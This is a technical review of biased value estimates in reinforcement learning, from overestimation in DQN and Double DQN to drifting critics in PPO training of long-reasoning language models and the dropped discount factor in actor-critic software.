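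In "Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning", van Hasselt, Guez and Silver let the agent play for 125,000 steps at regular intervals during training. They took the highest action value in each state it visited and averaged these values over those steps. (The published formula has "argmax", which would give the action itself, where it needs "max".) To get the true value, they ran the best policy from training for several episodes after training ended, and averaged the discounted return that followed each visited state. If the estimates were unbiased, their curve would end at this average.

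The true value is a single number for each agent, so the comparison applies only to the end of training. Even then, it compares the latest estimates with the value of the best policy found. If the final policy was worse than the best one, the estimates exceeded the final policy's value by more than the graphs suggest.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver plotted DQN's value estimates against the true values for six games, with six random seeds each, but did not tabulate the gaps. In four games, the estimates ended well above the true values. In the other two, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, they climbed so high that the graphs needed a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell as the estimates rose. DQN overestimated to some degree in all 49 games tested.

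Double DQN changes only the target. The online network chooses the next action, and the target network supplies its value. With this change, the estimates came much closer to the true values, and learning in Asterix and Wizard of Wor became much more stable. Scores also rose overall. On the scale below, 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a human tester:

| Test on 49 games | DQN | Double DQN |
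|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes from the usual start, median | 93.5% | 114.7% |
| Up to 5 minutes from the usual start, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% |
| Up to 30 minutes from positions in human play, median | 47.5% | 88.4% |
| Up to 30 minutes from positions in human play, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% |

In the five-minute test, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18. The score on Asterix rose from 70% to 180%, but the score on Centipede fell from 63% to 21%.

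Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver concluded that overestimation had caused the instability, since Double DQN still has all three parts of the deadly triad. The later study of the triad by van Hasselt and colleagues suggests that overestimation contributes to runaway values, but that a target that moves with every update does too. One variant used the older copy to choose the action and the current network to value it, which reduces overestimation but still lets the target move with every update. Impossible values appeared in 33% of its runs, compared with 61% for plain Q-learning. DQN's own target, which keeps the maximum but takes its values from the older, fixed copy, was more stable than either.

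### Deep Double Q-learning and a closer measurement

The two networks in Double DQN are far from independent, because one is an earlier copy of the other. Just after each refresh of the copy, they are identical and the method is ordinary Q-learning. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) instead trained two sets of action values on different batches of experience. When one set is learning, it chooses the next action and the other set supplies that action's value. The two sets share all but the last layer of the network.

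After every 250,000 training steps, the agent plays for 125,000 evaluation steps, almost always taking its greedy action. The overestimation is the average predicted value of the actions in completed episodes minus the average discounted return that followed them.

The actual return must use the same rewards and discount as training to be comparable with the agent's prediction. Suppose a game gives 200 points now and every ten steps after that, for a score of 20,000 over 1,000 steps. Limiting each reward to 1 reduces the total to 100, and discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces it to about 10.5. An agent that predicts 12 therefore overestimates by about 1.5, but comparing its prediction with 100 or 20,000 would make it look like a large underestimate.

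The evaluation also stops a game after 27,000 steps, even if the agent could have kept collecting rewards, so Nagarajan, White and Machado add the network's own estimate of what would have followed. This makes the measured return depend partly on the values being tested, but the effect is small. In 37 of their 57 games, no episode reached the limit. In episodes that did reach it, discounting multiplied the added estimate by less than 0.005 for over 98% of the actions.

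By this measure, Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents earned no rewards. Deep Double Q-learning overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and scored higher in 47. Its average score over the middle half of results was 31% higher.

Agents with lower value estimates did not always play better. When Nagarajan, White and Machado gave each set of values its own full network, the agent often underestimated, and its advantage over Double DQN shrank to 23%. Also giving each network its own replay buffer lowered the estimates further and substantially hurt the scores. Some of the improvement may therefore come from other effects of training two sets of values, such as better shared features.

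*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reviews several other methods meant to make the targets less noisy or more conservative. Averaged-DQN averages the estimates of past networks, Maxmin DQN takes the lowest of several estimates, and TD3, a method for continuous actions, takes the lower of two. REDQ draws random subsets from a larger group of value functions.

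Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, found that a DQN trained with a modern optimizer still overestimated its returns in all 57 Atari games. They added an output layer that spreads each update across all the actions in a state. This reduced the overestimation in every game, though they cannot yet explain exactly how.

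### Values that followed the returns

Not every deep network that plays Atari overestimates returns this much. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) compares predicted and actual discounted returns at every step of an episode for agents trained with Sarsa(λ), whose target uses the action the agent takes next instead of the highest-valued one.

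In an Asterix episode of 4,500 steps, the predictions were 0.59 too high on average, with a mean absolute error of 1.05. In an Asteroids episode of the same length, they were 0.23 too low on average, with a mean absolute error of 1.28. The predictions followed the returns closely except in a few short stretches. They were too high at the end only because the time limit cut off later rewards, which the agent could not predict.

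Asterix is one of the two games in which DQN's estimates rose far above the actual returns, so neither the game nor the use of a neural network makes this inevitable. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the maximum, because these were single episodes from the best agents and Sarsa(λ) differs from DQN in other ways. It learns from its current behaviour without replaying old experience, and it passes rewards back over many steps at once.

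The same researchers also tested 1,000 episodes of a Tetris variant, using a related method that learns state values. For an episode of average length, the predictions were 0.43 too low. They were too high in short episodes and too low in long ones, which would be expected even of good predictions, since they are made without knowing when the game will end. A gap in a single episode can therefore be due to chance, and detecting a bias requires averaging over many episodes.

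### Poor choices and changing choices

Overestimates do not necessarily hurt play, because raising every action's value by the same amount leaves the greedy choice unchanged. DQN played Pong optimally even though its values were slightly too high. Errors that differ between actions are riskier because competing actions often have very close values. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues cite a Double DQN agent for Seaquest whose action values averaged 15, with an average difference of only 0.04 between the best and second-best actions. An error of 0.05 on one action could therefore change the agent's choice.

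Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can leave with 4.5 now or walk on to a room with ten doors, each worth 4. If its estimates have errors uniform on [−1, 1], the highest estimate for a door is about 4.82, so walking on seems worth 4.77. The agent walks on, opens that door and gets 4. With exact estimates, it would have left with 4.5. Its choice was poor but consistent with its plan, because its earlier estimate assumed that it would open the door with the highest estimated value.

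Once learning stops, the greedy policy is stationary, so the agent repeats this mistake on every visit, and waiting does not reverse its choice. By the test of exact estimates, DQN is a poor estimator but has consistent time preferences.

While the agent is learning, its choices change surprisingly fast. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single update of a Double DQN agent changes the greedy action in about 9% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, the median answer was 1,000. Over the ten million updates of a typical training run, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. Even late in training, when scores had stopped changing, each update changed the greedy action in about 5% of states.

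Overestimation does not seem to be the main cause, because the changes were about as frequent when Schaul and colleagues trained the network on complete observed returns, with no bootstrapping and no maximum in the target. They were much rarer when only a linear layer was learning or when the method widened the gaps between action values. An update on a small batch of stored experiences also shifts the values of states outside the batch, and *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how these shifts change the policy, which then shifts the values further.

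During training, the agent might therefore choose differently in the same state a few moments later, even if it has learned nothing new about the game, because DQN keeps updating its estimates on replayed experience. The changes come from small shifts in the estimates of actions that are almost tied, and they would stop if the estimates became exact and stayed that way. This resembles dynamic inconsistency, but nothing in the update favours a reward because it has come nearer.

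## Critics that misjudge long chains of reasoning in language models

A deep Q-network chooses its actions directly from its value estimates. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often use two networks instead. The actor is the language model, which writes the text. The critic produces value estimates, which serve only to guide the actor's training.

### Writing as a decision process

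A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each action adds one token. For a mathematics problem, a checking program typically gives a reward of 1 at the end if the final answer is correct, and all other rewards are 0. The discount factor is normally 1, so a correct answer counts in full however long the reasoning was. The correct value of an unfinished response is therefore the probability that the current model will go on to answer correctly, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TPPO*.

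With no rewards before the end and no discounting, the Bellman equation requires the current value to equal the expected value after the next token. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of success. With probability 0.4 it writes a token that raises this chance to 75%, and with probability 0.6 it writes one that lowers it to 1/3. The expected value after the token is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.5, so the expected change is zero. *CreditFilter* (2026) relies on the same property when it treats the value as a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value.

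We can test a critic without knowing the true values. A correct value can jump at any single token, but the jumps must average to zero over many responses from the current model. A critic whose values tend to rise or fall with token position is therefore wrong.

The test has to follow the same responses from one token to the next and use the final reward as the last value of any response that ends. Otherwise it can find an inconsistency that isn't there. For example, if hard problems lead to longer responses, the responses still running at token 5,000 will have a lower average value than those running at token 100, even with a perfect critic.

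A critic can also pass the test for average drift and still be useless. If the model solves half of its problems, a critic that assigns 0.5 to every text has no average drift, but its values don't distinguish promising solutions from hopeless ones.

### How a drifting critic can shorten answers

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training method, uses the critic to calculate each token's advantage, or how much better things went than the critic predicted. PPO makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and limits the size of each update.

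The calculation starts from the one-step error δ, which is the reward plus the value after the token minus the value before it. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from this token onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step (γ is left out because it is 1):

A = δ₀ + λδ₁ + λ²δ₂ + ...

The advantage depends only on the immediate change in value when λ = 0, while at λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel, leaving the final reward minus the value before the token. A lower λ reduces the noise from later in the response but makes the advantage depend more on the critic.

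In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied models that write a long chain of thought, meaning extended reasoning before the answer. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model at ByteDance on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and similar sources. They first made two common choices, setting λ to 0.95 and starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, which is a network trained to score finished responses. Soon after training began, the responses became much shorter and the model's accuracy fell.

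The checking program scored only the answer, so it did not favour short reasoning. Even so, earlier tokens tended to have more positive advantages. Yuan and colleagues trace this to the reward model, which learned to score text only at the final token and tends to give text a low score when it is incomplete. When the reward model serves as a critic, its values therefore rise as the response nears its end, even if the chance of success has not changed. Values that drift in this way fail the test, and each rise adds a positive δ. Unlike the overestimation in deep Q-networks, this error starts with values that are too low.

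Positive advantages for early tokens do not by themselves explain why a model would stop sooner. A small example shows one way it can happen. Suppose the model would succeed 30% of the time if it answered now and 50% of the time if it continued reasoning. The critic gives the current text a value of 0.1, and this value would rise by 0.001 per token until it reached the correct 0.5. If answering takes a single token, the average advantages are:

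| Choice | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Continue reasoning | 0.02 | 0.40 |

With λ = 1, the critic's low value raises both advantages equally, so continuing still has the higher advantage, by the correct margin of 0.2. With λ = 0.95, answering gets full credit for exceeding the low value, while continuing gets credit only for the small rises in the critic's value over the next few dozen tokens. PPO would then push the model towards answering at once, although this lowers its chance of success.

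Other results fit this account. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that PPO did considerably worse than a method without a critic when λ was 0.95, but came close to it when λ was 1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that work, describes Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project in which plain PPO trained stably with λ and γ both set to 1. However, ordinary PPO uses the same λ to estimate advantages and to train the critic, so these comparisons change both at once.

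### Why λ is not a discount

The critic learns by moving each value towards a target equal to the old value plus the advantage. This target is a weighted average of the critic's own later values and the final reward. For a token 100 steps before the end, the reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Yuan and colleagues argue that almost no reward signal reaches the early tokens of a long response, and they call this decay the second cause of PPO's failure.

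The arithmetic is right, but λ works differently from a discount factor. With γ = 0.95, a certain success 100 steps away would really have a value of only 0.006. With λ = 0.95 and γ = 1, its correct value is still 1, because the weight that the reward loses goes to the critic's later values. These are the targets for a token 100 steps before a certain success:

| Critic's value at every token | Target with λ = 0.95 | Target with λ = 1 |
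|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.503 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A correct critic stays correct with either setting, so the decay matters only while the critic is wrong, when it slows the correction. With λ = 0.95, the later values in a target come from about 20 tokens ahead on average. So if the critic stored a separate value for every token, a correction would need roughly 500 rounds of training to move back through 10,000 tokens.

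A real critic is a network with shared weights, so both corrections and errors can spread faster than this. If the network cannot represent the correct values exactly, λ can also affect which approximation it learns. The actor also keeps changing while the critic is being corrected. A slow correction can therefore do lasting damage in practice, even though λ does not change which values are correct.

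### Two remedies and what the ablations test

Yuan and colleagues call their corrected method value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). It first trains the critic while keeping the actor fixed. The actor generates responses, and the critic learns to predict their final rewards with λ = 1. After this value pretraining, response length no longer collapsed.

The second change, decoupled GAE, uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ, such as 0.95, for the actor's advantages. Unlike separate discount factors, separate settings of λ don't change the correct values.

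Yuan and colleagues report a rise on AIME from 5.6% to 49.0%. But the first figure comes from runs with room for about 8,000 tokens and the second from runs with room for 16,000. In the shorter setting, VC-PPO reached 41.9%:

| Method, 8,000-token setting | λ for actor | λ for critic | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 1 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 1 | 41.3% |
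| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 1 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |

VC-PPO scored 29.4% in an ablation that removed decoupled GAE. The results of this run on AIME and on a science test are identical to those in the last row of the table, so it seems to have used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, it shows that the actor benefits from a λ slightly below 1, but it does not test whether λ = 0.95 harms the critic's training. No reported run removes only value pretraining, but some vary its length. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the AIME score was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

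*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from ByteDance, fills some of these gaps. It combined value pretraining and decoupled GAE with five other changes and raised the AIME 2024 score of a model of the same size from 5 to 60. Removing value pretraining, which corrects the critic's bad starting point, lowered the score by 49 points to 11. Removing decoupled GAE did less harm, lowering it by 27 points to 33. The two losses add up to more than the 55-point gain, so the remedies partly depend on each other.

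VAPO also adjusts the actor's λ to the length of the response, using λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × length), which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. It scored 60 with this rule and 45 without it. Even with the rule, the final reward has a direct weight of only about two billionths (e⁻²⁰) at the first token of a long response. So a tiny direct weight need not prevent learning if the critic's values carry information about the reward instead, as one would expect if λ is not a discount.

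When λ is below 1, the actor needs a good critic to avoid biased updates. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) correctly states that the advantage is biased unless the critic is exact at every state the model visits. Yuan and colleagues argue that the actor can use any value function without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the value before the current token, which adds no bias. The later values remain in the advantage and can bias it.

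### How accurate the critics are

Before VC-PPO, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) compared the predictions of PPO's critics with close estimates of the true values in *VinePPO*. They could make these estimates because a language model can be restarted from any point in a response. They ran 256 continuations from each reasoning step and treated the share that succeeded as the true value. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the critic's accuracy rose during training until about 65% of its values were within 0.05 of the true value. Averages of nine fresh continuations were that close 70–90% of the time.

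When given five possible next steps from the same point, the critic picked the best one about as often as chance for most of training. Estimating values from fresh continuations instead of the critic made each training step slower, but the 7-billion-parameter model still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time PPO took.

These critics had looked well trained because they accounted for most of the variation in their training targets, with an explained variance of 0.7–0.9. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li et al., 2026) suggests how both results can be true. After 256 tokens, the paper's critic already separated successful from failed responses very well across problems, largely because it recognised which problems were hard. But when it ranked different attempts at the same problem, it started near chance and improved only as more of the reasoning appeared.

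Explained variance can also mislead when a critic's training targets contain its own earlier value estimates, because the critic can match those targets without predicting the rewards. Qi and colleagues trained a critic on bootstrapped targets of this kind with λ = 0.99, and its explained variance quickly approached 1 while the actor's training remained unstable. Similarly, a value function can have small Bellman errors and large value errors.

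The critic's accuracy may also depend on how far along the response is. Kazemnejad and colleagues found larger errors later in the reasoning, perhaps because later steps are more varied and less like the training data. *Le Critique* (2026) predicts smaller errors later in Sudoku, where a nearly full grid is easier to assess than an empty one.

Wang and colleagues tested whether a critic's value at least rises and falls with the model's estimated chance of success. In one response, the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution, and its estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's value rose by 0.036. Over many such comparisons, the critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end. These errors need not produce drift, since missed rises and missed falls can cancel.

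One critic adds up a contribution from each token instead of predicting every value afresh. It got the direction right 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss. Average mathematics scores were 7.0 points higher than with PPO on one model and 8.4 points higher on another. These gains are large for such a small improvement in direction, so the new critic probably helps in other ways too.

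### Dropping the critic or repairing it

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which was used to train DeepSeek-R1, does not use a critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the rewards' standard deviation. If one of four responses is correct, every token in it gets an advantage of about 1.73, and every token in the other three gets about −0.58. The baseline is the same at every token, so no value can drift during a response. But GRPO penalises the good steps in a failed solution as much as the mistake that ruined it.

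Many developers stopped using critics after DeepSeek-R1, and research in 2026 has re-examined that choice. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They varied the batch size, the number of responses per update. A larger batch averages out GRPO's noise but not bias from PPO's critic.

PPO generally scored higher than GRPO with small batches, but GRPO matched or beat it with large ones. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9–2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, while GRPO led or tied with batches of 1,024 or more. On longer tasks, where the model operated a computer through text commands, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the two methods tied at 2,048.

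The extra computation needed for a critic was worthwhile mainly when computing budgets were small. On the computer tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At the largest batch, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less computing. These computer-task results come from one training run per setting, and the critics had access to information hidden from the actor, such as the grading tests.

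Qi and colleagues make a stronger case for critics. They train the critic on final rewards, keep its values within the possible range of rewards, and stop rescaling the advantages in each batch. With one response per prompt, their method matched or beat a GRPO variant that used 16 per prompt, when both used the same total number of responses. The comparison does not count the extra computing and memory that the critic needs.

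Jia, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report less clear results in *CVPO*. Their critic-based method beat a modified GRPO on all five mathematics tests, but VAPO lost to that GRPO on four of them. Their listed settings give the critic λ = 0.1, where VAPO uses 1. If that is not a misprint, it may have put VAPO at a disadvantage. They modified GRPO because response length collapsed to an extreme degree with the ordinary version. Since GRPO has no critic, a collapse in length is not enough to diagnose a drifting critic.

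The evidence favours keeping a critic when generating responses takes a lot of compute and batches are small, provided the critic starts out calibrated and learns from final rewards. With large batches, GRPO often performs as well with less compute.

### After the critic is gone

Developers normally discard the critic when training ends, and the finished model chooses tokens from its own learned probabilities without using a value function. If training with a drifting critic made the model answer too soon, the model will still do so after the critic is discarded.

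Some methods keep using a critic after it has been trained. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses a value model to guide generation after training, so errors in its values can affect the answers directly. Li and colleagues keep a frozen critic as the reward for further training. Their critic scored longer responses lower even when the problem and the outcome were the same. Using its raw score as the reward made responses 73% shorter within 100 steps. Correcting for length and reducing the score to pass or fail prevented this.

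Even in these cases, the problem is estimation error. With exact values there would be no drift, and the expected advantages would be correct for any λ. The reward and the discounting do not favour finishing early, since γ is 1. A model that has learned to answer too soon is not dynamically inconsistent, because its preferences do not shift from long reasoning at the start to an early answer near the end.

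## Actor-critic agents whose two halves discount differently

In games and robot control, γ is usually below 1, and most actor-critic software applies the full discount in the critic but only part of it in the actor's update. This mismatch remains even if every value is exact. It cannot arise when γ is 1, the setting mostly used in recent work on training language models, as Lee and Ryu (2025) note in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*.

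### The outer discount

The actor is a policy with adjustable parameters θ. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to θ raises the expected return fastest. Write ∇ log π(a|s) for the direction that makes action a more likely in state s. For the discounted return from the start of an episode, the gradient is the expected value of this sum over all steps t:

Σ γᵗ × Q(sₜ, aₜ) × ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

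Most software leaves out the first factor:

Σ Q(sₜ, aₜ) × ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Both versions keep the discount inside Q, which weights each reward by its distance from the action. The outer factor γᵗ weights the action by its distance from the start. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an action at step 300 brings a reward ten steps later. The discount inside Q gives that reward a weight of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The outer factor multiplies this by 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so the reward's weight from the start is about 0.044. Without the outer factor, the weight stays at 0.90, about twenty times as much. The discounted return from each later state therefore counts in full, however little it matters from the starting state.

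The difference is large in long episodes. Over 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, the outer factors add up to about 100, and the first 300 steps account for 95% of that. The software version gives all 1,000 steps equal weight. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, keep the factor in their mathematics but note that PPO omits it, and they consider the omission harmless.

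### An update that need not have an objective

Dropping the factor from the actor's update would be easy to justify if the resulting update were the gradient of some other sensible objective, such as average reward per step. Thomas showed in 2014, for a related method, that the update matches the gradient of average reward if the policy doesn't affect which states the agent visits. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that without this assumption the update need not be the gradient of any function.

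Their proof uses two states. In state 1 the agent can stop or go on to state 2, with no reward either way. In state 2 it can collect a reward of 1 or end with nothing. It goes on with probability p, which depends only on the parameter θ₁, and collects with probability q, which depends only on θ₂. The expected return is γpq with discounting and pq without. Write p′ and q′ for how fast the two probabilities rise with their parameters:

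| Update | Change to θ₁ | Change to θ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the discounted return | γqp′ | γpq′ |
| Gradient of the undiscounted return | qp′ | pq′ |
| Usual software | γqp′ | pq′ |

The software row mixes the other two. The reward comes one step after going on, so the critic discounts it once. Collecting brings the reward immediately, and that action is not weighted less for coming second.

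For a smooth objective with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, differentiating the θ₁ slope by θ₂ gives the same result as differentiating the θ₂ slope by θ₁. For the software update, the first gives γp′q′ and the second gives p′q′. These differ for every γ below 1 and at every setting of the parameters, so no objective has this update as its gradient, even within a small region.

If the software update were the gradient of some function, integrating it between two points would give the same total along every path. Take γ = 0.9 and raise both probabilities, p and q, from 0.2 to 0.8. The total is 0.108 + 0.48 = 0.588 when p is raised first, but 0.12 + 0.432 = 0.552 when q is raised first.

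The agent still learns the best policy here, even though its update has no objective. Both parts of the update are always positive, so the return improves at every step and p and q rise towards 1, which is best with or without discounting.

### The worst policy by both measures

Nota and Thomas also construct a case in which the agent follows the exact expected update, with no noise and no errors in the critic, yet approaches the worst possible policy under both the discounted and the undiscounted return.

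This can happen with only three states. Suppose two decisions look alike to the agent, so a single parameter sets the probability p of answering "yes" to both. At the first, yes gives a reward of −1 and no gives 0, and both lead to the second. At the second, no gives 0 and ends the episode, while yes gives 2 and leads to a third state with a reward of −100. With γ = 0, the discounted return from the start is −p. The undiscounted return is −p + 2p − 100p = −99p. Both returns are highest, at 0, when the agent always answers no, and lowest, at −1 and −99, when it always answers yes.

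The correct gradient includes only the first decision, because γᵗ is 0 afterwards, so it lowers p. The software update includes both decisions and weights each by its immediate reward. The first contributes −1 and the second +2, while the −100 comes too late to affect either term. The sum is positive, so p rises towards 1 and the parameter that controls it grows without limit.

The same thing can happen with a discount factor much less extreme than 0, such as γ = 0.99, if the episode is long. For example, there might be 100 steps between the two decisions and another 500 before the penalty, with no choices in between. At the second decision, the penalty then counts for 100 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.66. The two contributions are −1 and 1.34, so p still rises. From the start, always answering yes is worth about −0.51 with discounting and still −99 without it. The result is sensitive to γ, though.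 At γ = 0.991, the penalty counts for 1.09 at the second decision, and the update lowers p instead.

The failure also depends on the shared parameter. With a separate parameter for each decision, the agent would learn to answer no and then yes, which has the highest discounted return. It would still receive the −100, but because γ was set to 0.99, not because the outer factor was dropped.

The agent fails even though its update has an objective. Any update to a single parameter is the slope of some function, and in the γ = 0 version that function is p, so the agent is in effect maximising its probability of choosing yes.

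*Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) gives a milder example in a task that never ends. At each step the agent chooses 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The reward for choosing 0 is zero, and the reward for choosing 1 is −0.75 if the previous choice was 0 and 0.25 if it was 1. On the first step, the previous choice counts as 0, and γ is 0.5 throughout. At p = 0.5 the software update is zero on average, but the gradient of the discounted return, scaled by 1 − γ, is −1/16.

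The software update drives p to 1 from anywhere above 0.5 and to 0 from anywhere below. The correct dividing point is 0.75 for maximising the discounted return and 0.375 for maximising the average reward per step. An agent that starts at 0.6 therefore learns to always choose 1. This earns 0.25 per step in the long run, but its discounted return is −0.5, and the correct gradient for that return would have driven p to 0. Because the software update's dividing point lies between the other two, the update does not reliably maximise either goal.

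### Eight algorithms and a revised claim

Nota and Thomas surveyed the eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a widely used software library. They reported that all eight dropped the outer factor in both pseudocode and code, and that only one of the eight papers pointed out the resulting bias.

Three papers made false statements about this update. The A3C paper, which had 2,859 citations by February 2020, described its update as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the discounted return. The ACKTR paper presented a similar expression as the exact gradient. The soft actor-critic (SAC) paper correctly stated that such updates do not maximise the discounted return, but wrongly stated that they maximise average reward. Two more papers gave the correct gradient and then used this update without mentioning the difference. A sixth used wording that Nota and Thomas call misleading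 but not strictly false.

A revision published in October 2026 narrows several claims. Later papers had cited the theorem as showing that the update is not the gradient of any objective. The revision claims only that the update need not be the gradient of an objective, and only for updates that use data from the current policy and sum over whole episodes. The one-parameter examples show why the weaker claim is correct.

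The revision also corrects an earlier version's statement that PPO uses the objective it builds from each batch for a single step. PPO makes several passes over the batch. That objective does have a gradient, because the batch stays fixed, but the theorem concerns what happens as the policy changes and the data change with it.

The revision also treats methods that learn from stored experience more carefully. TD3, for example, averages over states that older policies visited, so its update estimates the one in the theorem only under further assumptions. The survey's count of eight out of eight is therefore too simple, though it still fits methods such as A3C and PPO.

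### Robots trained with and without the factor

*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2020) compared ordinary PPO, which omits γᵗ, with a version that restores it. The comparison covered 12 tasks, which combined two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, with several discount factors, and results were averaged over 30 runs. Ordinary PPO did better in 8 of the 12 tasks, even though both versions were scored by discounted return, the quantity that restoring γᵗ is supposed to maximise.

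They attribute this to late steps helping the network learn useful features. With γ = 0.95, the restored discount factors sum to only 20 over a 1,000-step episode, so the correct update barely uses most of the data.

To test this, they gave the network a second policy that never acted. The acting policy learned from step t with weight γᵗ, and the second policy with the remaining 1 − γᵗ. Late steps could then influence the acting policy almost only through the layers the two policies shared. This version improved on the corrected PPO in all 8 tasks and roughly matched ordinary PPO in 5 of them. In Ant with the lowest discount factors, the gain was unclear by the end of training, perhaps because the acting policy learned too slowly.

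Zhang and colleagues then made the late steps misleading by reversing the sign of every reward after the point where γᵗ falls below 0.05, which is step 59 for γ = 0.95. This barely affects the discounted return, but ordinary PPO now did much worse than the corrected version in 10 of the 12 tasks. The version with a second policy did about as well as the corrected one.

The agents could observe the time step, so the network could in principle have learned one behaviour before the reversal and another after it. It did not, which suggests that training on late steps interfered with behaviour at early ones, as in the yes-or-no example. Dropping the outer factor seems to help when the late part of an episode resembles the early part and to hurt when it does not. The evidence comes from two robots and one algorithm, so it is unclear how often each situation arises elsewhere.

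### Convergence with and without shared parameters

*Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the software update reaches the highest possible discounted return if the policy has separate parameters for every state. This is because, with exponential discounting, a single policy is best from every state. Improving the choice in one state never requires a worse choice in another, so the weights on different states affect only how fast the agent learns in each. The proof assumes exact updates and a chance of starting in every state, which rules out a game that always begins from the same position.

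The software update's wrong weights can even speed up learning. When each state has one best action and both updates use the same constant step size, Wang and colleagues derive the ratio of the software update's error to the correct update's error after long training. The ratio is the average, over all states, of a state's share of discounted visits divided by its share of actual visits, both under the best policy. If one of two states has 80% of the discounted visits and 60% of the actual ones, the ratio is (0.8/0.6 + 0.2/0.4)/2, or about 0.92, so the software update ends up with the smaller error. If that state instead has 60% of the discounted visits and 40% of the actual ones, the ratio is about 1.08, and the correct update ends up with the smaller error.

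For networks with shared weights, which none of this covers, Wang and colleagues bound how far the software update can differ from the correct direction. The bound shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ, but it can be loose. In an episodic task, the shares of visits with and without discounting differ in total by at most 2m(1 − γ)/(1 − α), where α is the largest chance that an episode is still running after m steps. If that chance is one half after 100 steps, the limit is 4 at γ = 0.99 and 0.4 at γ = 0.999. The first value is uninformative because two sets of shares can never differ by more than 2.

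Wang and colleagues also trained neural networks on two small grid tasks and on Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm. The two updates generally behaved more alike as the discount factor γ rose. At lower values of γ, the software update often learned faster, though in some settings of one grid task the corrected update improved faster at first.

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) compares the software update with the undiscounted gradient. It uses the fact that the undiscounted return equals the discounted value of the first state plus 1 − γ times the sum of the discounted values of all later states. In the chain of A, B and C, with values of 9.1, 9 and 10 at γ = 0.9, this gives 9.1 + 0.1 × (9 + 10) = 11, the plain sum of the rewards. The software update improves each of these values but ignores how the policy affects which states the agent visits. This ignored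 effect is multiplied by 1 − γ, so the bias vanishes as γ approaches 1.

Whether γ is close enough to 1 to keep the bias small depends on the length of the task. At γ = 0.99, the bias ruined the policy in the 600-step version of the yes-or-no example. *Theoretical Guarantees of Fictitious Discount Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2021) studies fixed-length episodes where the goal is undiscounted reward. It proves guarantees for both updates and finds that restoring the outer factor reduces the bias. Its policies have separate parameters for each state, so the analysis leaves out the effect on shared features that Zhang and colleagues measured.

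### Training with one discount and scoring with another

Training and evaluation can also use different discounts. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) points out that Atari agents learn from discounted returns, but researchers report their undiscounted scores. Castro recommends that researchers state both discount factors and use the same evaluation discount for every algorithm they compare.

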